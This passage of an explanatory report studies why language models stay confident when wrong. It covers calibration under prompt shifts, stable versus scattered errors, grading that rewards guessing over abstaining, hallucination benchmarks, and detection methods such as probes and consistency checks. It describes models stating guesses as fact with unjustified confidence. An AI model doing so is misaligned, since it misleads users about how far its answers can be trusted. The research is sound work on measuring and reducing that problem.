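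Changing a question's wording also keeps its difficulty roughly constant, because the required fact stays the same. In Suresh and colleagues' test, typos in 5% of the words raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on exam questions from 33.3% to 49.0%. If 30% of the model's users typed that badly, its overall error rate on those questions would be about 38.0%. But the effect of a wording change varies greatly between models. When O'Brien and colleagues tried four wordings of their instructions for changed arithmetic, accuracy varied a lot for Llama 3 8B but hardly at all for GPT-5. The effect measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another, particularly a newer one.

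The Princeton participants did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while most models did worse. This is evidence that the models' lower scores aren't just due to harder puzzles, even though the alterations change the right answer as well as the wording.

A better test would use Miao and Kearns's invented biographies but change the questions after training. Researchers could train a model on people who appear once, ten times and a hundred times, and measure its error rate on each group. They could then ask a new mixture of questions and check whether the overall error rate matches the one calculated from the group rates. The biographies already use four sentence templates, such as "was born on" and "birthday is". To change the wording too, researchers could leave one template out of training and use it only in the questions. If errors then rose equally in all three groups,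 wording and rarity would have separate effects. If errors rose mainly for people who appeared once, adding the two effects would underestimate the errors on prompts that combine new wording with a rare person.

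## Why confidence stays high when answers are wrong

When a model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar prompts, its confidence often falls too little or not at all, which makes its errors more harmful. Good calibration on one set of prompts may not carry over to another, and post-training can make a model more likely to state a guess as fact.

### Calibration depends on the mix of prompts

Calibration compares a model's average confidence with its accuracy over the prompts chosen for the test. As an invented example, suppose a model is always 90% confident in its answers to a set of original and altered puzzles, and gets 95% of the originals and 45% of the altered versions right. The table shows how its calibration changes with the mix of puzzles.

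| Share of altered puzzles | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 100% | 90% | 45% | +45 points |

When 10% of the puzzles are altered, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, because its slight underconfidence on the many originals cancels its large overconfidence on the few altered versions. Similar cancellation can occur in δ, the miscalibration term in Kalai and colleagues' inequality. When half the puzzles are altered, the same model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

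If the model lowered its confidence to 70% on every puzzle, it would be calibrated on an equal mix of original and altered puzzles. But it would be 25 points too unsure of the originals and 25 points too sure of the altered versions, and a user still couldn't tell which answers to distrust. To be calibrated on every mix, the model would need 95% confidence on the originals and 45% on the altered versions, so its confidence would have to drop sharply when the detail changed.

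A detail that counts against a familiar answer may not lower the model's confidence in it by much. In the earlier invented example of the cowboy riddle, the word "Monday" cuts the odds in favour of the old answer by a factor of 20, but the model's confidence in that answer falls only from 99.5% to 91%.

### Tests that change the prompts

Researchers found this problem in older classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested trained classifiers on increasingly distorted inputs, such as rotated digits and blurred photographs. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones. Because the researchers controlled the distortion and left the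 models unchanged, these results are direct evidence about distribution shift. However, badly blurred photographs are also harder for people to recognise, so some of the effect may come from difficulty.

A newer experiment with language models avoids that problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the puzzle example, this error is zero for the mix with 10% altered puzzles and 20 points for the equal mix.

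The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. They chose the temperature once using similar exam questions and once using Alpaca, a collection of general questions and answers. The last three columns give the calibration error in percentage points.

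| Model | Accuracy | No adjustment | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 66.8% | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 44.7% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.7% | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |

Each model's accuracy is the same in every column, so harder questions cannot explain the differences. For Llama and Vicuna, a temperature chosen on the wrong kind of data was worse than no adjustment. For OLMo, it worked almost as well as one chosen on the right kind, so calibration sometimes carries over. The comparison shows how well an adjustment transfers, not how an unadjusted model's confidence changes under a shift. Alpaca differs from the exam questions in both format and topic, and either could be responsible.

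The unadjusted models' calibration also depended on the test. On trivia questions with free-form answers, Vicuna had the highest calibration error of the four, 14.2 points, although it had the lowest on the exams. Mistral's error fell from 33.5 points on the exams to 7.4 on the trivia questions. But Jin and colleagues measured confidence on the trivia questions by how often repeated answers agreed, so part of the change may come from the method. They also picked these four models because their calibration was notably poor, so the figures are a bad guide to models in general.

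### Harder questions

Confidence can fail to match accuracy even when the type of question stays the same. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and asked 11 models to answer six sets of questions and state their confidence. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and a reading test, which were easier for them, all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. The logic result is less certain than the others because the researchers removed every problem for which any model failed to give a usable response, leaving only 86 of 230.

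These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability of being right rose by about 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only about 46.

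People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. It can occur without a general tendency toward overconfidence. If confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case. It stated 79.8% confidence on average but scored 53.0%, and its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of extra difficulty, as it would if its confidence never changed. For the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched the score (54.2%). Reasoning may have helped, but these models were also generally larger than the others. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

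LifeEval measures the effect of difficulty and involves no deliberate distribution shift, but it suggests how a shift could lead to overconfidence. If an unfamiliar prompt lowers a model's accuracy and the model's confidence responds only weakly to accuracy, a gap will open between the two, even if unfamiliarity has no direct effect on confidence.

Choosing questions for their difficulty can produce very large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that in June 2025 most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions written because the best models had nearly perfect scores on older tests. All the published scores were below 30%, so these models must have been close to certain of most of their wrong answers. But models were expected to do badly on these questions, so the result is weak evidence of how they do on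 ordinary ones.

### Scattered guesses and stable errors

Some wrong answers change when the user asks again, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Others stay the same, as in Wunderlich's car wash test, where 33 of the 53 models recommended walking in all ten runs.

Comparing repeated samples reveals guessing when the guesses differ. If ten samples give ten different dates, the entropy of the answers is log(10), or about 2.3, the maximum for ten samples. But if nine samples say the cowboy's horse is named Sunday and one gives the plain answer, the entropy is only 0.33. If all ten mention the horse, it is zero, the same as for a fact the model had learned well. Low entropy therefore shows that the model strongly favors one answer, but not that the answer is correct.

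In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They took each model's most probable answer to trivia and science questions. When that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples and counted the error as stable if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover four models and two question sets.

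| Measure of confidence | Scattered errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Some of the scores for agreement are below chance because right answers sometimes vary slightly more than stable errors, which hardly vary at all. Agreement fails here by definition, since the researchers selected the stable errors for their agreement. The other two rows, the model's answer probability and its judgment of its own answer, are more informative because they could have revealed errors that agreement missed. Both did much worse on stable errors than on scattered ones.

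Under this definition, many errors that nearly always repeat count as scattered. Even a wrong answer with a probability of 95% would appear in all 15 samples less than half the time. But Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes identical samples more likely by favouring the most probable tokens. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, this setting raises the first to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples match it rises from about 4% to 40%.

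Larger models do not seem to make fewer stable errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, scattered errors became much less common with size, while stable errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Stable errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, and checking whether a model gives the same answer each time would catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

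The cause of stable errors on ordinary questions is unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest that they come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, different models should often make the same errors. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a stable one. This counts against misconceptions as the main cause, though not decisively, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned more of the right answers.

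The study used ordinary trivia and science questions, and the researchers did not check how familiar any of them were, so it does not measure distribution shift. The results show that stable errors occur and that several confidence measures miss them, but not that unfamiliar prompts make these errors more common.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be sure of a wrong answer to a question that it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added text before each question, describing either a child asking for help with a big school project or two students preparing for a hard test. They kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly and measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, the probability gap between the two most likely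 tokens, and semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers were still above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Instruction tuning seemed to make this worse. With the child's message, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. *HACK* (2025) also found high-certainty errors in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

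These errors recur across the two introductions more often than chance would explain. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the sets of high-probability errors overlapped by 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors.

The Alice and Bob version, however, is a flawed test of knowledge. In the text, Alice is the smarter of the two, most students get at most three of the four questions right, and Bob will try his best to answer. A wrong answer could therefore be a reasonable continuation of a story about a weaker student. The text also states that guessing is better than leaving a question blank. The child's message has neither problem, so the errors it produced are better evidence.

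Of the experiments on confident errors, the one by Simhi and colleagues comes closest to isolating a shift in wording, because the required fact stays the same and the model can recall it. But nobody measured how rare the added introductions are in the training data, and ones in which a child asks for homework help may be fairly common there. The experiment also kept only questions that each model had answered correctly without an introduction, so its percentages describe the errors found and don't measure how much the introductions raised overconfidence overall.

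### Rewards for guessing

Post-training can change a model's confidence. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than after pretraining. Neither distribution shift nor question difficulty can explain the change, because OpenAI used the same kind of exam both times.

Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

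If a correct answer earns a point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever information the model has. When at least one of a finite number of possible answers is correct, their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

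The effect is clear on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, where two OpenAI models got the following results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four wrong answers for every right one. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got 43% right and o4-mini got 21% right.

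GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it answered nearly every question. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points, to 21.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. The model had some usable information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, but abstaining on them would have lowered its ordinary accuracy score.

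Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer that contains some false statements earns 5 or 6. They argue that developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, and so favour models that guess. This is plausible, but they do not test whether companies make decisions this way. Kang and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning gives more direct support, since their model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalised as much as a wrong answer.

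Right-or-wrong grading helps explain why a model gives an answer instead of abstaining, but it is a weaker explanation for why the answer sounds confident. A grader that checks only the date would give "possibly 3 July" the same mark as "3 July". The confident tone may instead come from training on human feedback. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, this training could teach a model to express more confidence, although their study did not test this.

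Stating a different reward in the prompt does not fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so guessing would raise their expected score only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. All four scored lower than a model that always abstained. They evidently still answered many questions on which their chances were below 75%, either because they overestimated those chances or because the instruction did too little to curb their tendency to answer.

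### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Some newer tests do report wrong answers and abstentions separately, but they define "hallucination rate" in different ways. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, it is the proportion of wrong guesses when a model does not know the answer. In other words, it covers only the questions that the model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

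By this definition, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 20.8/84.0, or about 25%, and o4-mini's would be 76.8/79.4, or about 97%.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) instead reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the subject correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, these rates would be 49% and 96%. Comparing hallucination rates across tests therefore requires checking what each test divides by.

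The next table gives AA-Omniscience rates for several models from 2026. Some rates come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, and others from a personal blog that relays its results, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | arrowtsx.dev |
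| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | arrowtsx.dev |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | arrowtsx.dev |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | arrowtsx.dev |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | arrowtsx.dev |

A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model in April 2026, answering 57% of questions correctly in its strongest setting. If the 86% applies to the same setting, the model answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on 6%.

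A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B has only about one billion parameters, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones or always abstains. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that some frontier models scored only slightly above zero.

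Later models may have improved a great deal. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definition of the rate is unchanged, the model would be wrong on at most about 2% of all the questions. The figure comes from a single news report and needs confirmation, and it may not be comparable with the rates in the table because the test has been revised. But if it is right, a model can answer many hard questions without guessing on most of the others.

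An abstention can also contain a confident error. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist. The researchers read 64 responses in which a model had declined to explain the concept. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related topics, and 11 of those 23 included some false information. A test that counts all 64 as abstentions would miss those errors.

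These benchmarks mainly measure how models handle difficult questions. SimpleQA, for example, includes only questions that at least one model had failed in a preliminary test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. This selects for hard questions, which may or may not be unlike the training data. A model that learned to abstain on such questions might still fail altered puzzles with full confidence, because its answers to those puzzles look well supported.

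## Detecting unfamiliar prompts and reducing confident errors

Developers can check a prompt before the model answers, give the model more time or information while it answers, or check the answer afterwards. These methods can work fairly well when a model lacks a fact, because its guesses then tend to vary. Altered versions of familiar puzzles are harder to catch, since the prompt looks ordinary and the model may give the original puzzle's answer every time.

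### Checking the prompt

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual a prompt is, for example from its probability or from the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompt and of known text. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software can decline the question or send it to a person.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied this idea to models that summarise and translate text. Their system uses selective generation, meaning that it abstains when it predicts that its output will be poor. They suspected that unfamiliar inputs harm such models more than classifiers, because generating text takes many predictions in a row. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a newer detector, reports that Ren and colleagues often saw a model trained to summarise BBC articles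 respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

A detector has a good chance of catching articles from another publisher, because they differ in many ways at once. An altered puzzle may be harder to catch because it can differ by a single word. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures distance using the average of the model's internal numbers over all the tokens in a text. If replacing "Sunday" with "Monday" in a 60-token riddle moves the numbers for that token by 30 units, the average moves by only half a unit, plus any effect of the change on later tokens.

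AP-OOD uses information from individual tokens, which should lose less detail, but it may still miss "Monday" because it is a common word in a normal place. A more promising detector might look for one improbable token in an otherwise very predictable passage. A model that has memorised the cowboy riddle should assign "Monday" a low probability there. This would work only for puzzles the model has memorised closely, and it would also flag harmless typos.

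An unusual prompt doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Saeed and colleagues deliberately left a prompt's distance from familiar ones out of their estimate of whether an answer is wrong. They explain that distance predicts errors on some kinds of questions but fails on others, including knowledge questions that resemble familiar ones but get confident wrong answers.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, directly estimate how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. Their probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, makes this estimate from the prompt, before the model has written anything. This takes less computation than generating one token. They score the probe by the average squared difference between its estimate and the share of correct answers in 100 attempts, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions,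 the probe scored 0.116, compared with 0.246 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.287 for random numbers.

On the harder SimpleQA questions, asking Qwen3-8B for its confidence scored 0.467 (lower is better), which was worse than random numbers (0.311), while the probe scored 0.031. The probe's score is less impressive than it looks, because if a model gets 5% of a test right, stating 5% confidence for every question is enough to score below 0.05. The probe may also fail on altered puzzles, because it may predict success when the model represents the prompt as a famous riddle.

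### Reasoning before answering

With extended reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps and uses them to produce its answer. This fails if an early step misstates the question.

The fairest test of whether reasoning helps is to give the same model the same trick questions with reasoning on and off. When Yan and colleagues did this with altered problems, turning reasoning on slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores and slightly raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The larger gains on letter counting and altered medical questions come from comparisons between different models, so other differences in training may explain part of them. Newer models do much better on some trick questions, but the studies do not show how much of this improvement comes from reasoning.

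Written reasoning may also have little influence on the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solved school mathematics problems when the researchers removed the entire reasoning trace. The models may have computed these answers internally or memorized them. If a model has memorized a wrong answer, it may simply write steps that end in that answer.

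### Looking things up

In retrieval, software searches the web or a private collection for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. These documents can supply a rare fact or one from after the training cut-off, such as the latest Olympic host.

Retrieval helps only if the model uses it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", apparently without searching the web. The researchers call retrieval an effective remedy but do not test it, and they note that some questions would remain unanswerable, such as those about unlisted birthdays.

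A search for an altered puzzle would mostly find the original. Roitblat's searches found thousands of pages comparing a pound of feathers with a pound of lead, but only one comparing a kilogram of feathers with a pound of lead. Finding the original doesn't necessarily make the error worse. In Yan and colleagues' test, putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because the model could compare the two versions, but most answers were still wrong. Models also garble documents they are given, as Ravichander and colleagues found with summaries, so they can answer wrongly even when retrieval supplies the right information.

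### Comparing two answers

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues test a simple check on finished answers, using four reasoning models and the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

The table shows results for prompts that did not mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers is the published score without a one-point penalty minus the published score with it, so rounding could make the share off by about a percentage point.

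| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also withheld some right answers, so a developer who used it would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

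Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an "open rubric", a prompt that states how the answer will be scored. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%. At that penalty, the open rubric raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. The check helped all four models at every penalty tested.

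The check also appeared to help when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, raising scores by one or two percentage points. But in that case, when the two answers disagreed, the model chose the better one instead of abstaining. This is sensible, since abstaining would be pointless, but it means that the improvements under different rubrics did not all come from the same check. The check also raised every model's score when there was a one-point penalty that the prompt did not mention.

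SimpleQA tests factual recall, and its results probably don't carry over to trick questions. If a model guesses evenly among 365 birthdays, two guesses agree only once in 365 attempts, so a check that rejects differing answers catches nearly all of them. But if a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, two answers will both be wrong in 81% of cases, both be right in 1%, and differ in 18%. The check then reduces wrong answers from 90% to 81%, but almost 99% of the answers that pass it are wrong.

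### Learning confidence from agreement

Answering every question twice takes a lot of extra computation, so Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do the extra sampling in advance. They sample two answers to each question in a set and record whether the two agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They then fit a formula that predicts agreement from the model's internal numbers, and use further questions to adjust its predictions to match the observed rate of agreement. In use, the model answers each question once and the formula outputs a confidence.

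One comparison per question is enough because the formula pools many questions. A single comparison can only give "agree" or "disagree", but across many answers that each have about a 70% chance of recurring, about 70% of the comparisons will give "agree".

Zollo and colleagues also tested the method with preparation questions from a different collection than the test questions. The table shows the average calibration error in percentage points for mathematics and general questions.

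| Method | Mathematics, same collection | Mathematics, different collection | General, same collection | General, different collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Token probability, adjusted using agreement | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Learned formula, adjusted using agreement | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 samples per question | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

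The first and last methods use no preparation questions, and their errors hardly change, so the tests with a different collection do not seem to be harder. The increases for the other two methods are therefore due to the shift. The learned formula still had a lower error than unadjusted token probability, though only slightly in mathematics. Adjusting the token probability still helped on general questions, but in mathematics it was worse than no adjustment. The formula held up better when the researchers changed the language of mathematics problems, with an error of 7.6 points compared with 13.5 for unadjusted token probability.

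A further limitation remains even without a shift. Let *C* be the stated confidence, *S* the probability that another sample would agree with the answer, and *Z* equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

|E[*Z* | *C*] − *C*| ≤ |E[*S* | *C*] − *C*| + |E[*Z* − *S* | *C*]|

The left side is the calibration error at confidence *C*. More preparation questions can shrink the first term on the right, but not the second, which is the gap between agreement and correctness. If a model repeats a wrong answer to an altered puzzle 90% of the time, the best possible prediction of agreement is 90%, which is 90 points too high as a measure of correctness. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits such errors.

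### Probes of internal states

Researchers can also use probes to check a finished answer for signs of error. They train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers for answers already marked right or wrong, then use it to score new ones. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats this as a form of OOD detection and flags an answer when its certainty score is at or below a threshold. The term "distribution shift" can be confusing here, because Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues' *HALLUSHIFT* (2025) uses it for a change in the internal numbers from one layer to another, not a difference between training and use.

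Probes can themselves fail under distribution shift, and how badly depends on what changes. *HACK* trained probes to catch errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer. Their performance fell by less than 5% when they were tested with a different kind of prompt. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from other models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

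Changing the task has less predictable effects. In *TriLens* (2026), moving a new probe between four benchmarks lowered its average score from 0.907 to 0.848, while an older probe's average fell from 0.778 to 0.678. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained detectors on trivia and tested them on reading comprehension. Their scores were about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen. The Llama score, inferred from the published average, was about 0.61.

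Other studies found weaker generalization. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple and sophisticated probes performed close to chance outside their training data, even on similar tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers across six fields of knowledge and five models, and found that they consistently performed worse outside the field they were trained on. Combining information from several layers may help. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that this worked better than separate probes for each layer across 20 pairs of different datasets.

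One likely reason for the mixed results is that a probe can learn features of its training questions instead of signs of error. If most of the wrong answers in training are about obscure singers, the probe may learn to flag answers about obscure singers. Testing it on questions about a different subject might reveal this, but testing it on another model's answers to similar questions would not.

Even a probe that ranks answers well needs a suitable threshold for flagging them. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the scientific answers and 2.5% of the commonsense answers were hallucinations. Thresholds chosen on datasets with many hallucinations gave an F1 score of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would give about 0.05. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

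### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also train the model itself to give better estimates. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether this particular answer is right. If three out of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first estimate is 37.5%, while the target for the second is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong.

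The reward falls as the squared difference between the model's confidence estimate and its target grows, where the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%. The model also earns a reward for right answers, because otherwise it could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

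Finlay and colleagues trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on new problems, on the difficult multiple-choice questions in GPQA, and on two sets of questions that test factual knowledge. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, using the second estimate. The last column shows how well CALIBER's estimate separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

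| Model size | Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | Error before training | Error after rewarding only right answers | Error with CALIBER | Separation with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 78.0% | 20.8 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 0.806 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 38.2% | 41.9 | 60.9 | 9.3 | 0.585 |
| 7 billion | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 27.6 | 31.7 | 8.2 | 0.809 |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 72.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 0.669 |
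| 30 billion | Mathematics | 81.7% | 13.7 | 16.2 | 2.2 | 0.797 |
| 30 billion | GPQA | 58.0% | 24.8 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 0.731 |
| 30 billion | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 29.8 | 41.8 | 11.1 | 0.857 |
| 30 billion | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88.7 | 94.2 | 39.9 | 0.673 |

CALIBER's benefits clearly carried over to other subjects, whereas rewarding only right answers made calibration worse in every test. But good calibration did not always help identify errors. On GPQA, the smaller model's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the smaller model had 5% accuracy and a calibration error of 29.6 points, so its average confidence was still between 25% and 35%.

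Results on familiar problems can be a poor guide to which training method will transfer to unfamiliar ones. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with a calibration error of 2.4 points, but its error on SimpleQA was 52.9 points, compared with 29.6 with the intended targets.

Reasoning changed the model's confidence only modestly. On the three unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's estimate rose by an average of about five points when its answer was right and fell by about 3.6 when it was wrong. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first estimate may depend on the subject, format or difficulty of a question. If so, an altered puzzle could get too high an estimate because it resembles an easy question that the model usually gets right.

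Developers might also avoid some overconfidence by preserving the uncertainty in a model's predictions early in fine-tuning. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best early on, then got worse while accuracy improved only slightly. They save the early version and penalize the later model when its probabilities move away from the early version's. This improved calibration on image classification and multiple-choice questions, but it can only preserve uncertainty that was present in the early model.

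### Training on known trick questions

A model trained on published trick questions and their correct answers may memorise those answers, as GPT-4 may have done with the feathers question. A higher score on the same questions would therefore not show that the model reads questions more carefully.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* looks for memorisation by editing questions in two ways. Some edits change a question's meaning, so the answer should change too, while others only rephrase it, so the answer should stay the same. A model that relies on memory may repeat its original answer after the meaning changes and get a rephrased question wrong.

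With trick questions, a model could also learn to reject the famous answer whenever it recognises a famous puzzle. The next table gives the results we would expect from each kind of learning, not experimental results.

| Question after training | Memorised the new answers | Rejects famous answers | Uses the changed detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzle, reworded | Possibly wrong | Usually right | Right |
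| Training puzzle with a different change | Usually wrong | Possibly right | Right |
| Original version of a training puzzle | Possibly wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Another famous puzzle, newly altered | Usually wrong | Usually right | Right |
| Original version of that other puzzle | Right | Wrong | Right |

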